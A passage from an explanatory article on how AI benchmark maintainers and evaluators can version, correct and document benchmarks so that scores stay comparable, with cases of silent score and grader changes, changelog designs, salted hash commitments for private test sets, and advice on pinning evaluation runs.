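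Notifying readers is harder for a benchmark edit than for an article edit. A publisher can attach a notice to the altered article, but benchmark scores appear in other people's papers, where the benchmark's maintainers can't add one. The researchers who wrote those papers could, but they don't know about the edit.

Faults that outsiders find raise the same problem. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) runs agents on benchmarks that other groups made. Liu found that one of HAL's agents often ended customer-service conversations in a way that didn't trigger the grader, and HAL stored the ungraded conversations as failures. Grading them turned the agent's 13-point deficit against another agent into a tie. Liu reported this and two other errors on 3 September 2026. Within five weeks, HAL's maintainers had confirmed all three and posted notices. The stored scores did not change, and as Liu points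 out, a notice on a web page doesn't reach someone who has already copied a number into a paper.

Some journals had obvious reasons not to disclose their edits. In three of the cases that Aquarius and colleagues added in 2026, MDPI made a peer reviewer anonymous after people had identified the reviewer as part of a "review mill", a group that produces formulaic reviews. MDPI attributed the change to privacy law. Retraction Watch reports that journals have also silently removed traces of ChatGPT from published articles.

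Benchmark maintainers may have less to fear from admitting a mistake than article authors do. Samsonau (2026), in *Visible, Trackable, Forkable*, argues that scientists hide errors because an error in a published paper can severely damage a career, while a software bug is routine and gets a patch. Maintainers share both situations, since they repair their tests like programmers but have usually published a paper about them. The teams behind OSWorld, Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath all announced their large revisions, so embarrassment did not stop them. Small fixes are more likely to go unannounced because writing a notice takes longer than making the fix.

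### Old scores in new tables

One silent edit can affect many comparisons. Suppose ten papers report scores before an edit and ten others report scores after it. The twenty papers form 190 pairs, and in 100 of those the two scores come from different tests. Researchers who reported scores before the edit could not have known that this would happen.

Readers cannot reliably tell from a paper's date which version of a benchmark produced its scores, because developers often copy rival models' scores from other reports instead of running the models themselves. A table published after an edit may therefore combine the developer's own score on the new version with rivals' scores on the old one.

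This kind of copying is common. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) examined a random sample of 40 technical reports on language models. In 22 of them, some or all of the comparison scores came from other reports, and only 8 reran the rival models under a single setup. The study used language models to code the reports, so the counts may be slightly off.

Researchers were copying scores from earlier papers before today's models existed. Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021) reviewed 769 papers by hand for *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*. Copying was rare before 2015, but nearly 40% of the papers from 2019 and 2020 compared their systems with copied scores, often without confirming that the scores were comparable. They also showed how easily such a comparison can go wrong. They scored one system's translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation,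 and got results from 25.5 to 27.8 depending on how they prepared the text. Researchers usually can't make a paired comparison with a copied score either, because they don't have the outputs behind it.

Copied scores can end up in statistical studies too. Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026), in *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy*, collected 564 scores for 51 models on tests of spatial and robotic reasoning. They ran the tests themselves for 159 scores and took the other 405 from model cards and papers, which they state they did not verify. For 25 scores, the published values conflicted and they used the median. If two conflicting values come from different versions of a test, their median is the midpoint between them, which is not a score on either version.

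Authors can copy scores more carefully. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a report on training an open language model, has six columns of copied scores and gives the source of every cell. It also warns that the table does not compare models under a common setup. On one customer-service benchmark, changing the model that plays the customer could change a score by up to 23.7 points. Readers can trace each score to its source, though the source may not give the benchmark's version either.

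Even clearly stated test conditions can be lost when people copy a score. In September 2026, ARC Prize published two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark: 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's. Many people then compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored with the standard harness. With the standard harness for both models, the gap is 55 points instead of 92. Constantin (2026) acknowledges in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that The Next Web, which published the article, had made the same comparison in its launch coverage. If people so quickly dropped a condition that ARC Prize published on launch day, readers are unlikely to learn of a benchmark version that nobody mentioned.

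### Why the benchmark case can be milder

A silent edit to an article can hide a reason to distrust the whole article, as happened with the Elsevier papers that journals later retracted. But a benchmark edit usually fixes a fault and makes later scores more accurate. Styles and Miller attribute GPT-4's eight-point rise on WorkBench to the benchmark becoming fairer rather than to an improvement in the model.

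A benchmark score also remains accurate for the version on which it was measured. For this reason, Pei and colleagues treat earlier scores as still valid after they replace their grading model. By contrast, a faulty figure in an article was already wrong when the journal published it.

However, an old score is useful in this way only if readers know which version of the benchmark it belongs to. In the arithmetic example, a reader who does not know about the old key will take 75.0% as a score on the current test.

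A silent benchmark edit usually does less damage to any one paper than a silent article edit, but it can make comparisons among many papers less reliable, mainly between models with similar scores. Liu notes that none of the errors in that audit changed which generation of models was stronger.

### The altered GPT-6 Astra announcement

In the closest parallel to a stealth correction, the reported scores changed, but no one has shown that the test did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced the model on 3 September 2026. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, used archived copies of the announcement to show that several figures changed that afternoon and again by the next day.

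| Figure | First archived copy, 2:23 p.m. | About 5:20 p.m. | Next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |

The hallucination rate measures how often a model makes up false information. Astra's FrontierMath score stayed at 97.6% in the archived copies while Fable 5.1's changed, so Astra's lead grew from about 10 points to almost 20 and then fell to about 15.

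Other changes helped Astra's competitors. On HealthBench Professional, a medical test, Fable 5.1 rose from 56.6% to 58.1% and Anthropic's Opus 5 from 54.5% to 56.4%. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a cybersecurity test rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, which made the new model's improvement look smaller. OpenAI said it was considering restoring the 5.5% figure because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers could not use.

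Few people saw the first set of figures. OpenAI published the page shortly after 2 p.m., withdrew it for reasons it said were unrelated to the scores, and then put it back. But it changed figures again after the page was widely available, so someone who copied Fable 5.1's 78% that evening had a number that was no longer on the page the next day.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model checkpoint, harness and run. The spokesperson said the company had made fixes so that the numbers would be its "best estimate of available model performance".

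That explanation fits the size of most of the FrontierMath changes. All the scores match whole numbers of correct answers out of 41, the likely number of private problems in version 2 of Tier 4. Fable 5.1 went from 36 correct answers to 32 and then 34, while Astra stayed at 40. Each problem is worth 2.4 points, so a second run could easily give a score several points higher or lower. But this doesn't explain why OpenAI changed a rival's score twice in about a day. Forlini reports that scores for other companies' models usually come from published leaderboards, so OpenAI may have switched sources.

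Random variation is a less convincing explanation for the changes in the hallucination rates, because both models' rates fell together and then returned to exactly their original values, as if OpenAI had switched between two sets of results. The test is OpenAI's own, and Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Fortune that the technical document released with the model doesn't even give the number of test items. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the second set of results came from another run, another grader or different questions.

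For an internal benchmark, a changed score and a changed test can therefore look the same to outsiders. The case is not evidence that OpenAI edited a test, and it does not show how often maintainers do so. It was also easier to uncover than an edited test set would be, because an archived copy of the announcement contains every figure that later changed, whereas an archived paper does not contain the questions behind its scores.

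### Benchmarks as software

A maintainer might reply that benchmarks are software and that users should expect updates. *Benchmarks as Software* gives good reasons for this view. It uses the term "maintenance debt" for the faults that build up after release and widen the gap between a model's score and the ability the test is meant to measure. An unrepaired benchmark is likely to get worse because of drift.

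This is a good argument for editing benchmarks, but not for editing them silently. Software normally has a version number, and a programmer who gets a bug report without one has to ask for it, because the current release may already fix the bug. Similarly, a reader who sees a score without a version number has to ask which version of the benchmark produced it. *Benchmarks as Software* itself calls for numbered releases with a public record of changes. But Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* warns that people who use the same benchmark name may not be running the same version, "if versioning exists".

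A software user can usually forget the old version after an update, but a reader comparing scores from 2024 and 2026 needs to know what the old version contained. Most readers of scores never download the benchmark, so they don't see its release notes. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the successor to the benchmark that XLANG Lab edited in place, limits comparisons to scores from the same official release. Its developers put each correction in a new release and leave the old one unchanged.

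Ordinary software version numbers may not be enough, because they show whether code is compatible, not whether scores are comparable. *Maintaining MTEB* (2025) describes a three-part version number for a large collection of tests of embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers. The first part changes when old code stops working, the second when maintainers add tasks without affecting existing results, and the third when they fix bugs or update the documentation. Under such a system, a grader fix that changes scores could look as minor as a corrected typo in the documentation.

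Readers risk comparing scores that a benchmark revision has made incomparable. The τ²-bench repair that moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth came out as release 1.0.1, with a changelog warning that banking scores were not comparable with those from earlier releases. The changelog for release 1.0.0 listed fixes to the airline tasks but included no such warning, although regrading old results under the new criteria reversed the order of two models.

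Some benchmark makers instead base their version numbers on whether scores are comparable. *EvEMTBench* (2026), a benchmark for protecting power grids, requires a new version whenever labels, splits or metrics change, but unaffected results keep their old version number. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), which tests whether detectors can spot malicious add-ons for AI agents, leaves the data from its paper unchanged and puts corrected labels in a new release. The stated aim is to stop updates from "silently changing the meaning of previously reported numbers".

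## Publishing a correction to a benchmark

To correct a benchmark without invalidating its older scores, a maintainer needs to keep an unchanged copy of the old version, give the new one a separate identifier and measure how far scores moved. Journals and data archives have been correcting published material for much longer, and several of their methods also work for benchmarks.

### How journals and data archives record changes

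A journal article has a version of record, the definitive text that other people cite. TSR, a journal on Lund University's publishing platform, counts everything from the abstract to the supplemental material as part of this version. In its policy, *Post-publication updates*, the journal asks that the version remain "extant, exact, and unaltered to the maximum extent possible". If the editors have to correct it, standard practice, according to Physics World, is to add a notice to the article explaining what changed and why. The notice usually has its own date and DOI, a permanent identifier that leads to a document even if its web address changes. Publishers can also register the notice with Crossref, the organisation where most journals register their DOIs, so that databases and reference managers can warn someone who still has the old text.

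Any correction is harder to make once copies exist elsewhere. TU Delft OPEN Publishing's *Publication Notice Reference Document* (2025) advises against changing even a title or keyword unless strictly necessary, because other organisations index the publications. Benchmark files are also copied into other people's evaluation packages, and a fix in the maintainers' repository does not automatically update those copies.

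Preprint servers number the versions of a text (v1, v2 and so on) and keep them all. This preserves the record with almost no effort, but authors don't have to explain what they changed, so readers may have to compare the versions to find out.

Some data archives, such as Zenodo, give each version of a dataset its own DOI and add a general DOI that leads to the newest version. A paper that cites only the general DOI, like one that gives only the benchmark's name, doesn't identify the version used. Maintainers who use such an archive should put the version's own DOI on the project page, where people look for something to cite.

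GenBank, the US public archive of DNA sequences, gives each record an accession number followed by a version number, such as U12345.1. If even one base of the sequence changes, the record becomes U12345.2, and the old sequence stays available. Changes to the description alone don't affect the version number. With this rule, nobody has to judge whether a change is important, and two researchers who both used U12345.1 know that they had the same sequence.

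Aquarius and colleagues want publishers to adopt submission systems that log every change publicly, which they say would make stealth corrections impossible. They also ask for clear definitions of each type of correction, since publishers still don't agree on when to issue one. In a news item from Radboud University, Aquarius said that even the fixing of a misplaced comma should be disclosed, with a date and a reason.

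A log can include trivial changes without giving readers too many notices to read. *Post-publication changes*, the policy of a journal that edits its articles through GitHub, allows cosmetic changes without a formal notice, but each one needs its own commit, a message giving the reason, and approval from at least one other member of the editorial team. Benchmarks in public repositories already have most of the tools for this, so their maintainers mainly need to add the notice for changes that matter.

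### Steps for the maintainer

1. Freeze the old version, including its grader and environment.
2. Decide whether the change can affect a score.
3. Give the revised benchmark a new identifier.
4. Regrade stored responses if only the answer key or grader changed.
5. Rerun models on any item whose wording, files or tools changed.
6. Do a bridging run.
7. Mark old scores with the version they came from.
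8. Publish a changelog entry that reports all of this.

A maintainer who can't afford new runs can still take most of these steps. It takes an afternoon to freeze the files, change the version number and state how many items changed. Readers can then calculate the largest possible shift in a score.

### Freezing the old version

*OSWorld 2.0* defines each release in a manifest, a short file listing everything that determines a score. The manifest gives the tags of the task dataset, the website code and the OSWorld code, along with hashes of the tasks and of the Ubuntu system images for each cloud provider. The paper's experiments used release v2026.06.24. Each run also records which release it used and whether it was verified, which separates official results from local experiments.

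Some tasks in the first OSWorld depended on live websites, so nobody could have frozen it completely. For the new benchmark, the developers built 31 websites, including an email service and a bank, which they can freeze along with everything else. Agents can still search the open web, so some drift remains possible.

Anyone who downloads a frozen copy also needs to know if a newer version exists. *f2x50* (2026), a benchmark for translating Fortran programs into other languages, keeps its released manifests unchanged. Its changelog and the archive's description of the dataset both link to corrections and later versions.

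*RealVuln* (Pellew and Raza, 2026) tests whether security scanners can find flaws in 26 deliberately vulnerable programs. It identifies each version of the benchmark by a hash of its contents. The manifest contains a hash of the labels, the exact commit of each program and a hash of the standard prompt. Changing any of these produces a new manifest, so the maintainers can't forget to change the version. This is useful because Pellew and Raza's company sells one of the scanners, which ranks first on the measure they prefer and sixth on a more common one. A rival can at least check that both rankings use the same labels.

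The hash has two weaknesses. It does not cover the code that matches a scanner's findings to the labels. That code accepts a finding within ten lines of the labelled flaw, and narrowing the limit to five lines could lower scores without changing the hash. The hash also does not show whether an edit corrected a typo in a label's explanation or reversed the label, so readers still need a changelog to learn how two versions differ.

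### Deciding whether a change can affect scores

The safest rule resembles GenBank's: a change to anything but the documentation counts as affecting scores, however small it looks.

A correction that a programmer could easily describe as a minor bug fix can greatly change a benchmark's scores. The grader for a set of 96 tax questions in LegalBench, a collection of legal tests, deleted full stops before reading a number, so it read $259,487.13 as 25,948,713. It also rejected every answer of zero, even when zero was correct. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* reports that repairing these two faults raised three models from 8 or 9 accepted answers to between 87 and 91. GPT6 Luna, which had led by one question, came last after the repair.

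Rules for counting answers also affect scores. The grader for ConditionalQA, which tests models on policy documents, skipped any question a model had not answered. Under that rule, Haiku 5.5 scored 58.6% and Gemma 4 31B scored 58.0%. When the same audit counted missing answers as wrong, Haiku stayed at 58.6% and Gemma fell to 47.2%, because 53 of Gemma's 285 answers were missing.

When the answer key or grader changes, the maintainer can grade the stored responses with both the old and new versions. If any mark changes, the revision affects scores. Even if none does, a future model might give an answer that the two versions grade differently, so the new version should still get a new version number.

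A correction also needs checking. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in research reports from their own fields. On hidden claims with known answers, the specialists were right 60.8% of the time. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds of reviewing the existing label alongside a model's evidence. People may therefore be better at settling a dispute about an answer than at writing the answer unaided.

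In the resulting procedure, a model submits evidence against a label, an auditor decides, and all models are then scored on the updated labels. This still favors models that can challenge labels, because each successful challenge raises the challenger's score, while correct answers from a model that never had the chance to challenge may still be marked wrong. A maintainer who gets most corrections from one developer should report this in the changelog.

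Some faults have no clear repair. The audit found 60 groups of identical inputs with conflicting labels in the test split of PolicyGuardBench, covering 143 of 11,545 records. The conflicts don't show which labels are right, but a model that always gives the same answer to the same input will be marked wrong on at least 61 of those records. If the maintainer removes such items, the audit's rule is to report both the original and the remaining number of items.

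### What counts as a major or minor change

MTEB borrows its three-part version number from software. *Iterative Data Curation with Theoretical Guarantees* (2025) adapts the same scheme to datasets in general, and *WirelessMathBench-XL* (2025), a test of the mathematics behind wireless communication, also uses it. In both, maintainers change only the third part when they correct an error.

The rule in *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is more helpful to someone comparing scores. A correction to the documentation needs only a line in the changelog, but a corrected label always requires a new release.

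| Benchmark | Corrected answer or label | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| MaliciousSkillBench | New release | New data source: new release. New leaderboard entry: same version |
| EvEMTBench | New version for the affected results | New splits or metrics: new version. Extra baselines: existing results can keep their number |
| OSWorld 2.0 | New dated release | Fix to the websites, code or system image: new dated release |
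| RealVuln | New hash and version tag | New program or prompt: new hash. Matching code: not in the hash |
| AusClinBench | Third number (1.4 to 1.4.1) | Reworded items or added models: second number |
| MTEB | New dataset version | Changed evaluation method: new task version. The software package has its own number |
| FrontierMath, first version | Third number (1.1.3 to 1.1.4) | Software library upgrade: third number. Larger token limit: second number |
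| WirelessMathBench-XL | Third number | New annotation round: second number |

In several of these schemes, harmless and important changes raise the version number by the same amount. FrontierMath moved from 1.1.2 to 1.1.3 because Epoch AI upgraded a software library, and to 1.1.4 the next day because it had corrected two problems and several scores. AusClinBench moved from 1.1 to 1.2 when nine items changed, and to 1.3 when two models were added to the results.

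AusClinBench has a release table that gives the date of each version, what changed and how many models it covers. According to a note under the table, a score is comparable only with scores from the same version or from a later one that added models and changed nothing else. The note also records that one item was rescored in version 1.4.1.

A simpler scheme would use two numbers. The first would change whenever a revision could change any score, and the second would change for all other revisions. AusClinBench's six releases would then have been 1.0, 2.0, 3.0, 3.1, 3.2 and 4.0, and a reader could tell without the table that only the scores from 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2 can be compared with one another.

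MTEB's maintainers version the task, dataset, model and code separately. Results record the versions of the package, datasets and models, so a corrected label shows up in the dataset version even if the package number barely changes. The scheme depends on people following it, however, and *Maintaining MTEB* reports that breaking changes sometimes came out in minor or patch releases, which frustrated frequent users.

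A single version number for the whole benchmark can also make a revision look larger than it was. *EvEMTBench* avoids this by versioning its parts separately. In release 1.1.0, one group of splits and the results that depend on them got the new number, while the untouched splits and their results stayed at 1.0.0. This requires the maintainers to know exactly which results depend on which files, which is easier with a dozen protocols than with a sprawling repository.

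Benchmarks that change on a schedule need version numbers even more. *OS-Omni* (2026), a test of agents that use computers, is planned for release in waves of 300 tasks named v1, v2 and so on, with results reported by version. Each wave is meant to be harder than the last, so a lower score on v2 would not show that a model had got worse. *DRAGOn* (2025), which tests question answering on a regularly updated collection of texts, automatically raises the middle part of its version number with each release. Its leaderboard can show one version or combine results from several recent ones, but only the single-version view guarantees that the models answered the same questions.

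### Regrading and rerunning

A single correction may require both regrading and rerunning. One item in AusClinBench is about how long an Aboriginal teenager needs preventive treatment after acute rheumatic fever. The answer key, from a 2017 review, gave ten years or until age 21. Since 2020, the Australian guideline has given five years or until age 21, whichever is longer. Nineteen of the 28 models gave the current answer and lost the mark for it.

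*AusClinBench* reports that when the saved answers were regraded, 18 models gained a mark and 8 lost one. A nineteenth model had also given the current answer, but it gained no mark because it had declined to answer as well. The benchmark asks each question twice, the second time with the relevant rule attached. Regrading could not correct the results for the second version because the attached rule was outdated, so release 1.4.1 lists those 28 results as unmeasured. Scores hardly changed, but the conclusion about whether the best model falls short of a 95% standard became less certain, and the number of items needed to decide it rose from about 205 to about 350.

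Release 1.2 had required new runs because nine items changed from free text to a list of options. Every model's score rose, by between 0.3 and 4.8 points, and one item went from no correct answers to 27 out of 28. Some of the rise came from fairer grading, since exact matching had rejected "the entire limb" where the key had "entire_limb". Some may have come from the options, because it is easier to recognise an answer than to produce one. Before the change, a model had failed one of these items both with and without the rule in 107 cases. A program that ignored punctuation and capital letters accepted 25 of them. If a person had read the other 82, the maintainer could have estimated how much of the rise was due to wording.

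It is usually better to rerun only the changed items and keep the other results. When one model took the first version of AusClinBench twice under identical conditions, 8 of its 284 results differed. A full rerun would mix such differences with the effect of the correction. But if the harness or environment has changed, every item must be rerun.

#### Epoch AI's partial rerun

When Epoch AI corrected two FrontierMath Tier 4 problems in January 2026, it regraded saved solutions to one problem and reran the other only on models that had scored above 10%.

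The remaining models kept the mark they got on the faulty wording. Tier 4 had 48 private problems, so a model needed five right answers to get another attempt. If a model with four could have solved the corrected problem, its score should have risen from 8.3% to 10.4%. Unless a weak model matched the faulty problem's answer key by luck, the rule can only make its score too low, which exaggerates its gap with stronger models.

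The bias is probably small. A model that solves 8% of the problems has perhaps an 8% chance of solving one more, so its expected loss is 0.08 × 2.1, or about 0.2 points. Since only two of the stronger models solved the corrected problem, the weaker ones may have had an even lower chance.

Epoch AI could have checked this with little effort by testing a random sample of weak models on the problem. If ten models had all failed, the share of weak models able to solve it would be below about 26% with 95% confidence, because 0.74 to the power of 10 is about 0.05. The average loss would then be at most 0.26 × 2.1, or about 0.5 points.

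An earlier partial rerun could have left a larger bias. When Epoch AI raised the token limit tenfold in November 2025, it reran only "a selection of recent, high-performing models". A token limit applies to every problem, so an older model that often hit the old limit could have failed many more than one problem because of it. Weak models that never reached the limit lost nothing, but the changelog does not give the number of models that reached it.

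The January entry is still more useful than most, because it gives the date, the type of fault, the rerun rule and the names of the models that solved each problem. It omits the old and new scores, so someone who had copied GPT-5.2 Pro's earlier score into a paper could work out that the two problems could have changed the score by at most 4.2 points, but would have to look elsewhere for the actual change.

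### The bridging run and the old scores

A bridging run should include models from across the score range, since repairs often help strong and weak models by different amounts. It should also include several developers' models, because a grader may penalise one company's style of answer. If the maintainer can run only a few models, the closest rivals at the top are a good choice because they are the most likely to change places, along with one weak model.

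The maintainer then runs each model on both versions in the same week, with the same harness, limits and settings. A new run on the old version is better than an old published score, because the model's provider may have changed something since. Repeating each run several times helps separate the revision's effect from ordinary variation. If only the answer key or grader changed, the maintainer needs only one set of responses, which can be graded under both versions.

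Bridging runs get harder as companies withdraw old models and websites change, so the best time to do them is just before the new version comes out. Maintainers may also be reluctant to learn the result. *Benchmarks as Software* calls a large audit "dangerous" because a reordered leaderboard may mean revisiting earlier claims about which agent is better. That possibility is a good reason to publish the result whatever it shows.

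The maintainer should publish each model's gains and losses separately, along with the change in its total, so that readers can judge whether to treat the two versions as one series.

Old scores should stay online under the old version's name. If the maintainer overwrites them, a reader who finds 75.0% in a paper and 75.5% on the leaderboard can't tell whether someone miscopied the number. Regraded scores can appear beside the originals. RealVuln's public dashboard, for example, is designed to show results for current and historical versions side by side. Scores from models that nobody could rerun need a visible mark.

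### A model changelog entry

The entry below is for the hypothetical 200-item arithmetic benchmark. Besides the wrong answer about the train journey, the maintainer has found an ambiguous question about a tank that holds 240 litres and drains at 8 litres a minute.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | 2.0, released on 1 June. Replaces 1.0 |
| Effect on scores | Scores on 1.0 and 2.0 are not directly comparable |
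| Item 17 | Answer key corrected from 145 to 155. A user reported the error on 12 May |
| Item 88 | "How long until the tank is empty?" now reads "How many minutes until the tank is empty?" The key is still 30. The grader accepts only numbers and had rejected "half an hour" |
| Unchanged | The other 198 items, the grader, the harness and the splits |
| Largest possible shift | 2 of 200 items, or 1.0 point |
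| Regrading, item 17 | Stored responses from all 31 listed models: 22 gained a mark, 4 lost one and 5 did not change |
| Rerun, item 88 | 27 models. The other 4 are no longer available. They keep their old mark on this item, and their scores could be off by 0.5 points |
| Bridging run | Model A: 75.0% to 75.5%. Model B: 65.5% on both. Model C: 88.0% to 89.0%. Model D: 49.0% to 48.5% |
| Old scores | Still on the version 1.0 leaderboard |
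| Old version | Archived with its grader, under its own DOI, with the SHA-256 hash of each file |

The warning about comparability comes near the top because many readers will stop there. The entry should also link to the item-level marks. Model B, for example, lost the mark for item 17 and gained the mark for item 88, so neither change is visible in its total.

The entry should credit whoever reported a fault and link to the discussion, because people are more likely to report faults when earlier reports had a visible result. The maintainers' audit newly identified only 14 of the 28 tasks repaired in Terminal-Bench 2.1. The rest came from Z.ai's earlier corrections or from users' reports and proposed fixes.

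### Secret test sets

The model entry includes a question and two answers, so publishing it would ruin a private test. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues divide a benchmark into its content and its design. The content includes the questions, answer key and marking rules, while the design covers what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. They recommend keeping the content private and the design public. A correction changes the content, so the maintainer has to describe the correction without revealing the changed material.

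These details are usually safe to publish:

- the date, the new version number and the number of items before and after
- how many items changed, and how many had a wrong key, an ambiguous question or a faulty grader
- which models the maintainer regraded or reran, and by what rule
- each model's old and new scores
- the results of a bridging run

The reasons given for a correction should stay general. AusClinBench keeps 112 of its 142 items private, but its report describes one of the private items as a recently changed adult vaccine recommendation for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, and notes that 25 of the 28 models gave the earlier rule. This information is useful to doctors, but a developer can also use it to work out roughly which rule to look up.

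Rerunning a model on a corrected problem can leak information to the model's provider. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out that testing a commercial model means sending it the questions, which its provider can record. If a maintainer reruns one corrected problem and then announces which models solved it, a provider with good records could identify the problem and learn whether its model's answer was right. Sending the corrected problem among many others makes this harder, as does correcting several problems at once. Regrading stored responses sends the provider nothing, which is a good reason to keep them.

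#### Committing to a hidden file

A maintainer can publish evidence about a hidden file without publishing the file. The method is a salted hash commitment, in which a salt is a long random string that the maintainer keeps secret:

1. Save the hidden items in a fixed order and format, so that the same content always produces the same file.
2. Generate a random salt of, say, 256 bits.
3. Join the salt and the file, and compute the SHA-256 hash of the result.
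4. Publish the hash somewhere that the maintainer cannot backdate, such as an independent web archive.
5. After a correction, repeat the process with a new salt and publish the new hash in the changelog entry.
6. When the test retires, publish both files and both salts. Anyone can then recompute the hashes and compare them.

In symbols, with s for the salt, m for the file and ‖ for joining them together:

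commitment = SHA-256(s ‖ m)

Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, so the maintainer cannot publish a commitment and later produce a different file that matches it.

The salt prevents a provider from guessing the hashed content. Suppose a provider has recorded a question whose answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and the maintainer has published an unsalted hash of that question and its answer. The provider could hash the question with each of the 1,000 possible answers and see which hash matches. With a secret salt, it would also have to guess the salt, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible values. An entire file with thousands of questions is hard to guess even without a salt, but adding one takes almost no effort.

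Separate commitments for each item are more informative than one for the whole file. The maintainer gives every item its own salt and publishes a hash for each. After a correction, only the changed items get new salts and hashes. If 198 of 200 hashes stay the same, outsiders know that at most two items changed, and they can calculate the largest possible shift in a score without trusting the maintainer's count. The grader needs a commitment too, or the maintainer could change the marking without changing any of the 200 hashes. Separate salts also let the maintainer reveal and retire one disputed item while the others stay secret.

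AusClinBench has no published hash of its private items, and its report mentions this as a limitation. MaliciousSkillBench publishes checksums for material it is not allowed to redistribute, so that anyone who gets the material from the original source can confirm that it is the same.

#### What still needs an outside check

A commitment proves only that the file revealed later is the one the maintainer had when publishing the hash. It doesn't show whether the maintainer used that file to produce the scores, whether the new answers are correct, whether the published reason for the change is true or whether a developer has seen the questions. If the maintainer never reveals the file, outsiders can't check it against the hash, although an unchanged hash still suggests that the item hasn't changed.

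An outside checker has to look at the items to settle these questions. The maintainer can show both versions and their salts in confidence to someone trusted. The checker recomputes the hashes, compares the files, judges the corrected answers and regrades a set of stored responses to see whether they reproduce the published scores. This is much less work than running the whole benchmark, and the checker can publish a short statement that reveals no questions.

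The checker should have no stake in the scores. Truong, Wang and colleagues give the example of NIST's face recognition tests, for which NIST keeps the test images private, runs the companies' software itself and publishes detailed reports. They rate trust in NIST as high and trust in Scale AI's private leaderboards as moderate, partly because Scale AI also prepares training data for its clients. Even a neutral checker could leak the questions, so the maintainer may prefer to show only the changed items and a random sample of the rest. The checker can compare the sample with the published hashes, provided that the checker, not the maintainer, chooses it.

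## Recording the version when running and reporting a benchmark

Even if maintainers number their versions and publish a changelog, readers depend on the people who run the benchmark to record which version they used. This is easiest at the time of the run, because a year later the downloaded copy may be gone and nobody may remember where it came from.

### Pinning a run

Pinning means fixing the exact version of the data, code and environment that a run uses. Evaluation software usually downloads a dataset by name from a host such as Hugging Face. If the user doesn't specify a version, the host sends the latest files, so the same command can load different answer keys in May and June.

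To prevent this, the user adds a commit's identifier, called its hash. Inspect Evals is a collection of evaluation tasks built on the UK AI Security Institute's software. Its guide, *Best Practices for Evaluations*, recommends giving the commit hash as the dataset's "revision". For files on GitHub, it recommends an address that contains a commit hash instead of a branch name such as "main", because a branch address leads to the newest version.

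A commit hash identifies the files, but the host may not keep them forever. If the licence allows it, the user should store a copy and record its SHA-256 hash, so that someone can still compare two runs if the repository disappears.

Evaluators can save the environment as an image, a package containing the operating system and installed software. An image's name can later point to a newer build, so the record needs to include the image's hash. The harness, the software that runs the evaluation, also needs to be pinned to an exact version. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, has a script that pins its evaluation software to an exact release or commit and then locks the versions of the packages that software depends on.

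An image preserves only what is inside it. In the Hugging Face forum post *Long-term reproducibility for `load_dataset`?*, a user reports that code which had worked about ten months earlier now failed while loading a dataset. The image was the same, so the user suspected a change on Hugging Face's side. The user got an error message, but if someone had corrected the dataset's labels in the meantime, the same image could have loaded the new labels without any sign of the change. Storing the data inside the image avoids both problems.

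Pinning a version preserves its known mistakes. A laboratory that pinned the arithmetic benchmark in April will keep marking 155 minutes as wrong after the maintainer has corrected the answer key. Somebody therefore has to check for a newer version before each round of tests and decide whether to switch to it.

The complete raw responses are worth keeping for regrading, along with the item identifier and mark for each. Many harnesses extract a short answer from the response before grading it, and if the evaluator stores only that answer, nobody can later correct extraction errors. For agent tasks, the grader may inspect the files or database that the agent left behind, so the evaluator has to save those too. Failed requests need their own label, or someone regrading the run may mistake a dropped connection for a wrong answer.

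### A complete score record

Suppose the hypothetical arithmetic benchmark is called Arithmetic-200. The table compares the usual way to report a score on it with a record that identifies the test.

| Form | Text |
|---|---|
| Usual report | Model A scores 75.5% on Arithmetic-200 |
| Full record | Model A (release of 20 May 2026, temperature 0, no tools, one attempt): 75.5% (151/200) on Arithmetic-200 v2.0, public test split; data commit 4e1b97c, SHA-256 a93f…07d2; grader v2.0; harness 3.1, task version 2; image SHA-256 51c8…e6b0; run on 3 June 2026; no failed requests; responses archived under a DOI |

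The hashes are shortened here, and the full ones can go in an appendix. The record covers all five checks for comparing two scores. The raw count shows whether the run covered all 200 items.

The benchmark and the harness need separate versions because harness developers usually write their own implementation of a benchmark, including its prompt. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) compares two common prompt styles on the same science questions. Mixtral-8x7B scored 56.7% with one style and 81.3% with the other, while GPT-NeoX-20B did worse with the style that gave Mixtral its higher score. Both runs used the same items and answers, so a dataset commit alone would not have explained the gap.

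A headline has no room for the full record, but it can include the version next to the score, as in "75.5% on Arithmetic-200 v2.0". If the maintainers don't number their versions, the evaluator can give the commit and download date instead. For a private test, the evaluator can say who ran it and when, and include any hash the maintainers have published.

Tables with copied scores need a version for every cell. If the original source doesn't give one, the honest entry is "version unknown".

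### SacreBLEU's signature

Machine translation researchers have had a record of this kind since 2018. They commonly compared systems by BLEU score, which depends on details such as how the scoring program splits text into words.

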